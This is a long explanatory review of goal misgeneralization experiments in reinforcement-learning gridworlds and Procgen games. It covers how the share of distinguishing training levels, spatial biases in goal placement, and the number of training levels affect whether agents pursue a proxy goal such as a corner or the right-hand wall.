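For each environment, the team wrote one generator that produced mostly distinguishing levels and another that produced non-distinguishing ones, then drew training levels from the two in proportions α and 1 − α. They tried values of α from 0.001 to 10 percent, plus 0 and 100 percent for comparison. They trained the agents with PPO and domain randomization, which here meant drawing a new batch of mazes from the fixed mixture before every round of updates, so an agent had no small set of mazes to memorize.

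After training, the team tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels, for 512 steps per level, and averaged the return. Some test mazes are unsolvable, so the highest achievable average return is somewhat below the theoretical maximum, and agents trained only on distinguishing levels are a better benchmark. In Cheese in the Corner, the averages cover eight training runs with different seeds.

| Environment | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Training steps | α needed to avoid the failure |
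|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 200 million | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | 200 million | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 400 million | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents did well on the usual levels but poorly on the distinguishing ones, where they scored highly on the proxy goal. The thresholds are approximate because the team sampled α on a logarithmic scale.

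With α at 1 percent, agents trained by domain randomization still tended to go to the corner, even though the cheese was elsewhere in roughly 15,600 of their training mazes. That figure is 1 percent of the about 1.56 million mazes in a run of 200 million steps, at 128 steps per maze.

The change from one goal to the other is also less abrupt than "threshold" suggests. For one trained agent per setting in Cheese in the Corner, the team kept the walls and the mouse's starting cell fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Agents trained at higher α collected the cheese in a larger part of the maze, though some missed it at isolated positions. An intermediate average return can therefore come from an agent that reliably gets the cheese in some positions and ignores it in others, rather than one that behaves inconsistently everywhere.

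### What longer training changes

If longer training reduces ε, it should also reduce the share of distinguishing levels that an agent needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish, with three seeds per setting. They extended training with domain randomization from 200 million to 1,500 million steps and evaluated the agents every 100 million steps.

At α = 0.1 percent, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, further training brought diminishing returns. Even after 1,500 million steps, the agents were less robust than those trained with most of the adversarial methods were within 200 million. The team considers the result consistent with the theorem and describes the overall benefit of longer training as slight.

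A simpler explanation also fits the result. An agent may need to meet a certain number of distinguishing mazes, with their share mattering only because it affects that number. At α = 0.1 percent, 1,500 million steps contain about 11,700 such mazes, not far below the 15,600 that were enough at α = 1 percent in 200 million steps. At α = 0.01 percent, the longer run contains only about 1,170, fewer than the 200-million-step run contains at α = 0.1 percent. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. That would require holding the number of distinguishing mazes fixed while changing the number of ordinary ones.

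Whichever explanation is right, the number of counterexamples needed differs between tasks. About 15,600 distinguishing mazes were enough in Cheese on a Dish but too few in Cheese in the Corner.

### Keys and Chests: a proxy made by scarcity

In Keys and Chests, the proxy comes from the number of objects in the maze, not the goal's location. Only opening chests earns reward, and keys are scarce in training but plentiful in testing. Matthew Barnett proposed the design in 2019, as both teams acknowledge.

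When chests far outnumber keys, the keys limit how much reward the agent can earn. Almost every key the agent finds will soon open a chest, because the agent is likely to come across one on the way to the next key. Collecting keys and opening any chests along the way is therefore close to the best policy.

Langosco and colleagues built the first version, in which the agent kept collecting surplus keys. Throughout training, its average return on the test levels stayed far below its return on the training levels. They did not vary the mixture of training levels, so their result covers only the extreme case where no training level has surplus keys.

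The version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues varies the share of training levels with more keys than chests, which earlier work had not done. Each level has either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests, so the mouse can open at most three chests and the maximum number of rewards is the same in both. The episode ends when the mouse has opened three chests or after 128 steps. Agents trained by domain randomization collected too many keys unless at least about 10 percent of training levels had 10 keys.

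The two classes of level are less clear-cut here than in the cheese mazes. The mouse needs some keys whatever its goal, and picking up two keys before opening a chest is sometimes the fastest plan. If all the keys lie on the best route between the chests, collecting every one doesn't slow the mouse down, even in a level with ten. With an unlucky layout, collecting keys early can slow it considerably in a level with only three. The team therefore classifies levels by the number of objects and calls them only approximately distinguishing or non-distinguishing.

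Pursuing the proxy also reduces the return less, at least when time is not short. Suppose an efficient mouse opens its three chests at steps 20, 40 and 60, earning a discounted return of about 2.89. If collecting extra keys delays each opening by 50 steps, the return falls by 5 percent, to about 2.74. If the delay is long enough to push the last chest past the 128-step limit, the mouse loses about a third of its return. The loss from collecting surplus keys in a distinguishing level therefore depends on the level's layout.

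One comparison run shows that a shift in object counts in either direction can hurt performance. Agents trained only on levels with ten keys and three chests did noticeably worse on unseen levels with three keys and ten chests. Having plenty of keys in every training level removed the incentive to hoard them, but it also left the agents poorly prepared for levels where keys were scarce.

### Why the thresholds differ

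The share of training levels that had to separate the goal from its proxy was about 10 percent in two gridworlds and about 1 percent in the third, while 2 percent made a large difference in CoinRun. Neither team established why. Several explanations are plausible, and the experiments provide more evidence about some than about others.

The best-supported explanation is that agents need more counterexamples to unlearn a proxy when the network can detect it more easily. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and the dish play almost symmetrical roles, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the dish easier to detect by marking its position in six identical channels and the cheese's in one. When they marked both in a single channel, agents trained by domain randomization were fairly robust even at small values of α. Adding dish channels made the failure significantly more common. Since the maze-generating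 rules and the reward stayed the same, this is direct evidence that the share of levels that must separate the goal from the proxy depends on how the agent perceives the proxy as well as on the levels.

The same idea may explain why Cheese in the Corner needed a larger share of distinguishing levels, though here it is conjecture. In Cheese on a Dish, the rewarded spot moves from maze to maze even at α = 0, so the network must learn to locate an object and go to it. It then only has to transfer this skill from the dish to the cheese. In Cheese in the Corner at α = 0, the network can perform perfectly without locating the cheese, so it has to learn from the distinguishing levels both to find the cheese and to prefer it over the corner.

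How much an agent loses by pursuing the proxy probably matters too. A mouse that takes an empty dish ends the episode and gets nothing, whereas one that visits an empty corner can still reach the cheese and lose only a few hundredths of a point. In Keys and Chests, collecting surplus keys may only delay the agent. If so, agents in both environments with high thresholds can pursue the proxy and lose little.

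But the amount of lost return cannot fully explain which agents learn the proxy. At α = 1 percent, a mouse that settles in the corner loses about 1 percent of the attainable return, and the mice still went to the corner. Randomly placing the coin in 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels largely corrected the agents there, even though the estimated loss was slightly smaller, at 0.8 percent.

Accidental rewards could explain some of this difference. An agent running right touches more than half of the displaced coins, so it often receives reward for a coin away from the end wall. A mouse heading for the top left corner has no reason to pass cheese at the bottom right, and PPO cannot reinforce a route that the mouse never tries. This explanation is also conjecture, because neither team measured how often its agents came across displaced goals during training.

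Another suggestion, made by adamShimi in a comment on jbkjr and Langosco, is that an agent might need fewer counterexamples when the true goal is only slightly more complex than the proxy. However, adamShimi noted that CoinRun needed very few randomly placed coins, even though "move right" looks much simpler than "go to the coin". Either the gap in complexity matters less than the proposal implies, or human intuition is a poor guide to what is complex for a convolutional network.

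The two teams also trained their agents differently. Koch and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents with a learning rate (the scale of each parameter update) of 0.0005, ten times that of the gridworld agents. Their entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its actions somewhat random, was also ten times that of the two cheese environments. More randomness would help an agent find a displaced goal by chance, and a different learning rate could change how close training gets to the best policy. Even within the gridworld study, Keys and Chests had the higher entropy bonus and twice as many training steps. The figures of 1, 2 and 10 percent therefore apply to particular combinations of task, network and training settings, and none is a safe default for a new environment.

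## Where the goal appears and the agent's spatial biases

The share of distinguishing levels measures how often the goal and its proxy differ, but not where the goal is in those levels. In CoinRun and most of the maze games, training and testing differ mainly in the goal's location, so "spatial bias" is a natural explanation for the failures. The term can refer to a bias in the levels or to one that an agent learned from them.

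### Biased levels, directions and places

A level distribution is spatially biased when the generator puts the goal in some areas more often than others. Researchers can measure this bias from the generator, without training an agent. An agent that trains on such levels may learn to move in a particular direction, such as right, or to go to a particular place, such as the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues call these directional proxies and location proxies.

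An agent that follows a direction prefers the same move everywhere and has no stopping point, whereas an agent heading for a place should turn back if it overshoots and be willing to move away temporarily to get around a wall. Training levels rarely separate the two. In CoinRun, for example, moving right and going to the right-hand end require the same actions. An experimenter has to let the agent go past the place to tell them apart.

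### The end wall in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues built a permeable end wall into CoinRun, so the agent could either stop at the wall or carry on through it. It carried on in all 114 cases. If the episodes were independent, an agent that stopped at the wall more than about 2.6 percent of the time would probably have done so at least once. This is evidence that the agent's goal was to move right rather than to reach a place at the wall. The goal could still be a place further on, such as the rightmost point of the level, because moving right leads there too.

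Everything beyond the wall was also new to the agent. Touching the coin ended each training episode, so training had neither rewarded nor penalized any action past the coin's usual position.

The critic had instead learned to predict much higher returns at the end of a CoinRun level than elsewhere. The team found this by comparing its return estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The team also calculated how sensitive the estimates were to each pixel and found them at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin, but cautions that the coin may still have had some influence.

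In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked at around time step 35, just before the agent went through.

A single bias in the levels therefore produced a directional proxy in the actor and a location proxy in the critic, even though both use the same convolutional layers. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two have different inductive biases. The mismatch could persist because it caused no errors in the training levels. Near the wall, the critic only had to predict a large reward soon, and the actor only had to keep moving towards the wall. The team warns that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every state.

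The proxy in Maze is harder to classify. Langosco and colleagues call it a location proxy, but the mouse starts at the bottom left and cannot go past the top right corner, so a preference for moving up and right would also end there. The walls are some evidence that the mouse learned a location. Only one route joins any two squares, and the route to the corner can lead down or left, so a mouse that always preferred up and right would get stuck in dead ends.

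Even so, "corner" only approximately describes where the mouse goes. In the network that Mini and colleagues studied, the mouse sometimes stops short of the top right, and in one maze it settles towards the bottom right instead. The corner's position in the image also varies, because extra walls pad the smaller mazes to fill a 25 × 25 grid.

### Widening the goal region

If an agent learns a place because the goal is always there, spreading the goal over a larger area should weaken the proxy. Langosco and colleagues tested this by training maze agents with the cheese placed at random inside a square region in the upper right. The region's side length ranged from 1 square, where the cheese was always in the corner, to 16, where the region contains 256 squares, or 41 percent of a 25 × 25 maze. They then tested every agent with the cheese anywhere in the maze.

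Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was "quite large". The team does not say exactly how large. They were somewhat surprised that the proxy persisted, because going to the corner is an imperfect strategy once the cheese can appear elsewhere in the region.

Mini and colleagues later examined the networks trained at sizes 1 to 15. The networks trained at sizes 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares. The size-5 network had never seen cheese outside those squares during training, but it reached the cheese there in 71.4 percent of the mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. Widening the region modestly can therefore make a large difference. Even the size-15 network occasionally missed the cheese.

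The change may come early because, in a region of size 2, the cheese is at most one square from the corner in each direction. A mouse that heads for the corner will cross the cheese or finish next to it. At size 5, the cheese can lie on a branch that leaves the route to the corner much earlier, because squares that look close together may be far apart along the paths. Going to the corner then no longer brings the mouse to the cheese, so training would favor responding to the cheese's position. This is conjecture, since neither team measured how often the routes separated in training.

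The size-5 region also shows that α depends on how precisely the proxy is defined. If all 25 squares were open and equally likely, the cheese would be away from the exact corner in 96 percent of levels, and those levels would penalize the proxy "go to the corner and stay there". A mouse that went to the upper right and then looked for nearby cheese would lose much less, because with γ = 0.999 an extra 20 steps reduce the return by only about 2 percent. Training could therefore eliminate the narrow proxy and leave the broader one almost intact.

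Some of the improvement in the sweep is automatic. The test put cheese anywhere, including inside the training region, so a larger region made more test positions familiar. In 25 × 25 mazes, a mouse that always found cheese inside its training region and found it half the time outside would succeed 52 percent of the time at size 5 and 68 percent at size 15, without any change in how it responds to cheese in unfamiliar places. The effect is stronger in smaller mazes, since a region of size 15 covers all of any maze up to 15 × 15. The comparison between sizes 2 and 5 avoids this problem because it includes only cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares.

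Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a different kind of sweep in Cheese in the Corner. In most of their training levels, the cheese was exactly in the top left corner. In the remaining share, α, they placed it at random within a c × c region, with c ranging up to the full 13 × 13 grid. When they tested agents with the cheese placed anywhere, those trained by domain randomization had low returns at every value of c.

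At c = 13, this generator matches the one in their main experiments, where an α of about 10 percent was enough to prevent the failure. The low return at c = 13 therefore implies that α was smaller in this sweep. Widening the region apparently does little when the cheese is rarely outside the corner. Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, drew the cheese's position from the wider region in every training level of their sweep.

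The effect of a region of a given relative size also varies between games. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position over the last fifth of each CoinRun level, and their agents learned to follow it anywhere. The mouse trained with a 5 × 5 region, which spans a fifth of the width of the largest maze, missed the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes where it had to choose. The two experiments used different training algorithms and networks, so the game may not be the only cause of the difference.

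### When the mouse goes to the cheese

The size-5 network pursues the cheese in some mazes and not in others, so researchers can use its choices to learn which spatial features matter. Mini and colleagues recorded one run in each of 10,000 randomly sampled mazes, then discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with cheese in the top right 5 × 5 squares. The network succeeded in 71.4 percent of the remaining 5,239 runs. In an earlier sample of 10,000 mazes, they had found a success rate of 69.1 percent.

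If the mouse were pursuing only the cheese, the distance to it should not affect whether it went there, because nothing else in the maze gives a reward. To find out what did affect the choice, the team measured straight-line distances and path lengths between the cheese, the decision square and the top right of the maze. With one further measure of the cheese's position on the grid, this gave 11 possible predictors. They entered these into logistic regressions, which model the probability P of reaching the cheese as

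log[P / (1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here each x is a distance and each b is a fitted coefficient. A negative coefficient means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when that distance is greater.

Used individually, six of the 11 measures predicted the outcome better than always guessing "cheese". All six were distances from the cheese to something else, and all had negative coefficients. The distance from the decision square to the corner did not improve on that guess.

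These six distances are highly correlated. For example, the distance from the cheese to the corner square is almost the same as its distance to the corner region. When predictors are correlated, a regression can divide the effect between them almost arbitrarily and even reverse a sign. The team therefore repeated the analysis on 2,000 random splits of the data and on random subsets of the predictors. It kept three distances whose signs it judged stable. Together, these three predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy.

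| Distance | Accuracy on its own | Coefficient with all three | Accuracy of the other two without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top right square, straight line | 77.3% | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 75.4% | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner contributes most. Removing it lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, while removing either of the other two lowers it by less than one point.

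The coefficients cannot measure the effect of each additional square, because the mouse would then almost never reach cheese more than a few squares away. The team presumably rescaled the distances first. If it measured them in standard deviations, the fitted intercept of 1.355 means the mouse reaches the cheese about 79 percent of the time when all three distances are average. Moving the cheese one standard deviation further from the corner, with the other two distances unchanged, would lower this to about 49 percent. These figures only illustrate the model. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the size of the coefficients and put more weight on their signs.

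The sign of one coefficient is also uncertain, because it changes with the number of distances in the regression. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese has a coefficient of +0.523 when the regression includes all six distances and −0.516 when it includes only three. The group's earlier analysis had included a fourth distance, from the decision square to the corner region, which had a positive coefficient that nobody could explain. The group later dismissed that result as a statistical artefact.

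Mini and colleagues are confident that the number of steps to the cheese affects the mouse's choice, partly because they compared mazes that differed in path length but not in the other two distances. The mouse was far less likely to go for the cheese when the path was longer. They are less sure about the straight-line distance to the cheese, though they suspect it matters too. If it does, the mouse is responding to how close the cheese looks as well as how far it has to walk, whereas an optimal policy would generally depend only on the number of steps.

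The corner distance could matter because cheese attracts the mouse more strongly near the places where it appeared in training. Its effect could also partly reflect the size of the maze, since cheese can be far from the corner only in a large maze, where the mouse has more chances to take a wrong turn. Two examples from the same group favour the first explanation. The mouse made a four-square detour to collect cheese towards the right-hand side of one maze, but in another it would not go two squares out of its way for cheese near its starting point.

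Mini and colleagues ran the same three-distance regression on the networks trained at sizes 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. In all 13 networks, greater distance from the corner and a longer path both went with a lower chance of reaching the cheese. The coefficient for straight-line distance from the decision square was less consistent. It was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one.

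The corner coefficient did not shrink steadily as the region grew. It was −1.935 at size 3 and −1.726 at size 15. The coefficient describes how the chance of success varies with distance, not the overall success rate, so these values don't imply that the size-15 mouse missed the cheese as often as the size-3 mouse. They do suggest that its remaining failures still depended on where the cheese was. However, much of the cheese in the size-15 sample lay inside the training region, so the coefficient may partly reflect a difference between familiar and unfamiliar positions.

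### Moving only the cheese

The regressions compare different mazes, so the walls and the size of the maze change along with the cheese's position. The heatmaps that Abdel Sadek and colleagues made from their 122 Cheese in the Corner levels avoid this problem because only the cheese moves. The colour of each cell shows a policy's average return over 512 steps when the cheese was there.

The maps show gradual improvement with α, but also isolated "blind spots" where a policy did poorly. A general pull towards the corner does not readily explain a single missed cell surrounded by cells where the policy succeeded. The policy might have failed to recognize the cheese there or taken a wrong turn on the way.

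Such cells are weak evidence individually. An unsuccessful episode lasts 128 steps, so the result for a position where the mouse always fails is based on only four episodes. The maps also come from one wall layout and from the first of eight training runs at each setting. They are good evidence that success depends on the cheese's position, but they cannot show whether the same positions would be difficult in other mazes or for other seeds.

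Even when the walls are held fixed, moving the cheese away from the corner usually changes the length of the path to it as well. An experimenter could separate the effects of path length and distance from the corner by making maps for many layouts and comparing cheese positions that are equally far from the mouse but at different distances from the corner.

### Number of positions or location

A larger goal region lets the cheese appear in more squares, which also cover a wider area and lie further from the corner on average. The region sweep therefore cannot show whether a mouse needs to see the cheese in many positions or in positions that are spread out.

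One proposal from an online discussion of the maze network would test whether the mouse is limited by the number of cheese positions in training or by their clustering near one corner. Instead of using the 25 squares of a 5 × 5 region, the generator could put cheese only in 25 squares scattered over the whole maze during training. The test would then put cheese in other squares. If the number of positions limits the mouse, it should do about as well as the size-5 mouse, which reached the cheese around 70 percent of the time. If the clustering limits it, it should do much better.

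The person who proposed the control expected the mouse to find the cheese nearly every time. A member of the group that had studied the network also thought scattering the cheese had a good chance of producing a mouse that pursued it throughout the maze. Nobody appears to have published a result from this experiment.

A success would still have more than one explanation. Scattering the cheese makes going to the corner a much worse strategy in training, because the cheese is usually far from the corner. It also makes the test easier, because the test positions are closer to the training positions. If the 25 squares were spread evenly over a 25 × 25 grid, with one in the middle of each 5 × 5 block, every test position would be within two squares of a training position, both horizontally and vertically. With the original region, the far side of the maze is 20 squares from the nearest training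 position.

A third group of mice, trained with cheese placed in a 5 × 5 block at the centre of the maze, would help separate these explanations. The cheese positions would be as numerous and clustered as in the original experiment, but no longer near a corner. If these mice went to the centre and ignored distant cheese, clustering alone would be enough to produce a location proxy. If they followed the cheese everywhere, the corner would seem to matter, although the result could also be due to the centre being closer to the rest of the maze.

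One participant in the same discussion suggested training with two blocks of cheese positions, one at the top right and one at the bottom right. Each could be 4 × 4, for a total of 32 squares, close to the original 25. No single corner would then be a good proxy, but both blocks would lie to the right of the starting point. The proposer expected a mouse trained this way to reach the cheese well over 69 percent of the time, and more often than one trained on a single 6 × 6 block. The member of the original group leaned towards expecting the mouse to end up far to the right, either high or low in the maze, when it missed the cheese. That would be a directional proxy like the one in CoinRun, whereas training with a single block had led mice to a corner.

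## How many different levels the agent trains on

The level-set size is the number of different levels an agent trains on. Procgen builds every level from a seed, a number that fixes the generator's random choices, so an experimenter sets the size by choosing how many seeds to use. An agent trained on 200 seeds may play a million episodes, all in the same 200 levels.

A larger set of levels does not necessarily contain the kind of variety that separates a goal from its proxy. If the generator always puts the cheese in the corner, a mouse that goes to the corner loses no reward, even across a million mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels and concluded from the failure that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

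In an example from Shah and colleagues, training lacked variety in the situations the agent faced rather than in layouts. The agent collects apples in a grid while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always around. Agents trained on these episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step tests after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this because those episodes included stretches without monsters.

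*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) lists a training environment that is "not diverse enough" as one possible source of goal misgeneralization, whereas Langosco and colleagues say the failure requires an environment diverse enough to teach robust skills. These statements are compatible only if the first refers to variety in where the goal appears and the second to variety in the rest of the level.

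### What agents learn from a few levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how an agent's skill depends on the number of levels it trains on. They trained CoinRun agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The team repeated the experiment in RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it and needs memory to explore well. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, and its CoinRun results come from the larger of two networks.

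| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | RandomMazes, training levels | RandomMazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

An agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels scored nearly perfectly on them but failed a third of new levels. The number of levels needed to generalize also depends on the network. A smaller network solved only 87.6 percent of new levels after training on 16,000.

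In their later Procgen work, Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 in all 16 games. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to score as well on new levels as on training levels. Beyond a certain point, adding levels often improved scores on the training levels too. The team attributes this to easier levels teaching skills that help with harder ones.

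Another of their experiments shows an extreme case of memorization. The agent always played the same levels in the same order, starting again from the first whenever it failed, and it rarely got past the twentieth. In most games it became competent at the early levels, but almost nothing it had learned transferred when the team shuffled the order and drew new levels. Procgen's games are deterministic, so a memorized series of moves works every time in the level it came from.

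### What the network detects

A network without memory can't count its moves, so it has to recognize its place in a memorized route from the picture alone. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports signs of this in a CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels. Its critic's estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps remained. The features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant background objects.

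By contrast, their main agent, trained on many random levels, had features in one of its middle layers that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws, and these features affected play. When the team edited the weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws, the share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent.

The team then trained two agents at each of seven training set sizes, and two researchers judged how many of eight features in each agent were interpretable. With 100 training levels, the agents completed about 63 percent of new levels, and the researchers found on average 20 percent of the features interpretable. The figures were 74 and 14 percent with 1,000 training levels, 97 and 68 percent with 10,000, and 99 and 84 percent with 100,000.

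Hilton and colleagues propose a "diversity hypothesis" to explain this, though they call it "highly unproven". It says that whether a network develops readable features for one aspect of the game, such as its objects, depends on whether that aspect varies enough across the training levels. CoinRun randomizes the arrangement of objects, and the readable features detect objects. The ratings are subjective, the raters could partly guess the number of levels from the critic's graphs, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear.

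Even if this is right, training on many levels doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the right goal. In CoinRun the coin is always at the end of the level, wherever that falls, so training never requires a coin feature that works away from a wall. Hilton and colleagues describe one moment when the critic's estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent because a yellow-brown background shape beside a wall registered as a coin. That is a single incident, but it is the sort of error one would expect from a detector that had only ever needed to work beside a wall.

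### Newer results on level counts

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms that agents trained on more levels learn more transferable skills, but it also shows that no fixed number of levels is enough. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared agents trained on 200 levels of eight Procgen games with a policy that moves at random. After 8 million steps, the CoinRun agents averaged 5.72 on new levels, against 3.28 for random play. The Heist agents did no better than random play, averaging 2.88 against 3.15. Training for 25 million steps raised the Heist score on the training levels to 6.94 but did not change the score on new ones.

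Keshari also found that an agent's apparent competence can depend on how the tester chooses actions from its policy. In the game Miner, agents on new levels scored about five times as high as random play when the tester sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, but below random play when the tester always took the most probable action. A study of goals that used the second method could mistake a capable agent for an incapable one.

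The number of levels needed also depends on the training method. *Latent learning* (2025) reports that cutting the number of gridworld maps from 3,072 to 100 badly hurt the performance of agents trained by reinforcement learning, although 100 maps were enough for agents that learned by imitating an expert. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent without a planning component matched the planning agents only when it got a new task in every episode.

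Two results complicate the trend. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) compared navigation agents trained in one scene with agents trained in four. The agents trained in four did better in unfamiliar scenes but worse on new pairs of start and goal in familiar scenes, perhaps because similar pairs require different routes in different scenes. Four scenes is very few compared with Procgen's training sets, so this may be a problem only when there are very few training scenes.

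Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built a gridworld in which they could separately vary the number of layouts, the objects in a task and the structure of its subgoals. More variety of each type reduced the drop in success when the agent moved to new tasks. Only a greater variety of subgoal structures clearly helped agents keep or improve their performance on old tasks after training on new ones. The team explains that an agent can reuse one order of subgoals across many layouts but has to learn a new order for each new structure. But when agents trained on a series of ten task distributions, very high diversity made their performance on the new tasks plateau. The experiment separates the number of levels from the kind of variety, but it measured only success at the rewarded task, so it doesn't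 test which goal an agent pursues when two goals would lead it to act differently.

### From incompetence to a competent proxy

These results suggest a slightly uncomfortable argument about adding levels:

1. More training levels make an agent more competent in new levels.
2. An agent has to be competent in new levels before it can misgeneralize its goal there.
3. Extra levels in which the proxy loses no reward give training no reason to favour the true goal.
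4. So adding such levels can turn an agent that fails in new levels into one that competently pursues a proxy.

The link between the number of training levels and competence is well supported, with the exceptions above. However, most of these experiments tested agents on new levels of the same kind, with the coin still at the end, and competence on those levels might not carry over to levels where the coin has been moved. It probably does in CoinRun, where dodging a saw is the same task wherever the coin is.

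Goal misgeneralization requires competence by definition, but competence comes in degrees. A CoinRun agent trained on only 100 levels solved two thirds of new ones, so it had enough skill to run past a coin in many of them. Training on too few levels is more likely to rule out goal misgeneralization in Heist. An agent that does no better than random play in new levels has no recognizable goal there, so an agent trained on 200 levels of Keys and Chests might show no proxy goal at all.

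By definition, extra non-distinguishing levels add no reward signal that favours the true goal over the proxy. The maze experiments fit this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated new mazes before every round of updates, and their agents still learned the proxy when distinguishing levels were rare or absent. But extra levels could change which goal is easier to learn. On the diversity hypothesis, a network trained on 100 levels may be unable to detect coins, and so could not learn to pursue them even if that earned more reward. Training on tens of thousands of levels might teach it to detect them, making the true goal learnable. Langosco and colleagues found a slight edge over the invisible-coin baseline at 100,000 levels, which is compatible with this hypothesis, but the edge was far too small to show that the agents had learned the true goal.

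Training on more levels eliminates some proxies that exist only by coincidence. Suppose the background colour of a maze is unrelated to the route. The chance that it still matches the correct turn, left or right, in every training maze is 1 in 1,024 with 10 mazes and about 1 in a million with 20. A network can memorize mazes by combining many such cues, but each cue becomes less reliable as the set grows. A rule in the generator, such as always placing the cheese in the corner, holds in every maze, so adding levels does not eliminate the proxies it creates.

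No published study appears to have varied the number of levels and measured which goal the agents learned. The argument's conclusion is an inference from separate experiments and is limited to the claim that the change *can* happen.

The closest example of an agent that trained on many levels and still pursued a proxy goal is the Heist agent in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, an online summary of a master's thesis. Its small network failed to learn a successful policy on the usual 200 to 500 levels and needed an unlimited number. In training, it had to collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, before it could reach the gem. The experimenters then put it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks, which made the keys useless. The gem and the three keys lay in separate arms, and the agent collected the blue key 93 percent of the time. Without a comparable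 agent trained on fewer levels, it is unclear how this preference depends on the number of levels.

A direct test would take little work, since most of the parts exist. An experimenter could train CoinRun agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 levels with the coin always at the end, then move the coin and count how often each agent dies, runs to the end or collects the coin. Repeating the test with an invisible coin would give a baseline for how often agents reach the coin by accident. If the argument is right, agents trained on more levels should die less often and run to the end more often. If larger training sets also make the coin easier to pursue, the agents' collection rate should exceed the baseline by a wider margin as the set grows.

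### Small sets and rare counterexamples

The number of levels has a more direct effect when the generator produces distinguishing levels only occasionally. If each of N levels is distinguishing with probability α, independently of the others, then

P(no distinguishing level in the set) = (1 − α)^N.

For α = 1 percent, the chance that a training set of 200 levels contains no counterexample to the proxy is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. Training longer on such a set would not add one. With 1,000 levels the chance falls to about 0.004 percent. It takes 299 levels to have a 95 percent chance of at least one counterexample. For α = 0.1 percent, the chance of drawing none is 82 percent with 200 levels and still 37 percent with 1,000.

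Sets that contain counterexamples also vary in how many they have. At α = 1 percent, a set of 200 levels has two on average, but 27 percent of such sets have exactly one. Two agents trained with the same nominal α could therefore learn from quite different evidence, and an experimenter who drew a new set for every run might attribute the resulting differences to randomness in training.

An agent trained on a finite set of levels also sees the same counterexamples repeatedly. In a run of 200 million steps with 128 steps per episode, it would play each of 200 levels about 7,800 times. If two of those levels were distinguishing mazes, they would provide about 15,600 episodes in which the corner is the wrong place to go. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents had the same number of these episodes at α = 1 percent, but theirs came from about 15,600 different mazes.

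If two mazes repeat during training, the mouse could learn to follow the cheese, or it could memorize those mazes as exceptions, recognizing them by their walls, taking a stored route to the cheese, and heading for the corner everywhere else. Both policies earn the maximum return on the training set. An agent can therefore train perfectly on a finite set of levels and still pursue the proxy in new ones, provided its network can tell the exceptions apart. Training methods that replay a stored buffer of levels could have the same problem.

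Nobody knows how many different exceptions it takes before following the cheese becomes the easier solution. The RandomMazes agents needed far more than 1,000 mazes to become reliable in new ones, and at α = 1 percent, a set with 1,000 exceptions would contain about 100,000 mazes. The mouse probably needs fewer exceptions than this suggests, because the ordinary mazes also teach it to find its way around and the exceptions need only redirect it. In CoinRun, about 2,000 different levels with randomly placed coins, 2 percent of the set, were enough for a large improvement. In a 500-level set, 2 percent would be ten levels, and nobody has tested whether ten are enough.

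The experimenter can easily tell the two outcomes apart by testing the trained mouse on the distinguishing mazes from its training set and then on new ones. A mouse that has memorized exceptions will take the cheese in the old mazes but go to the corner in the new ones.

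## How open the layout is

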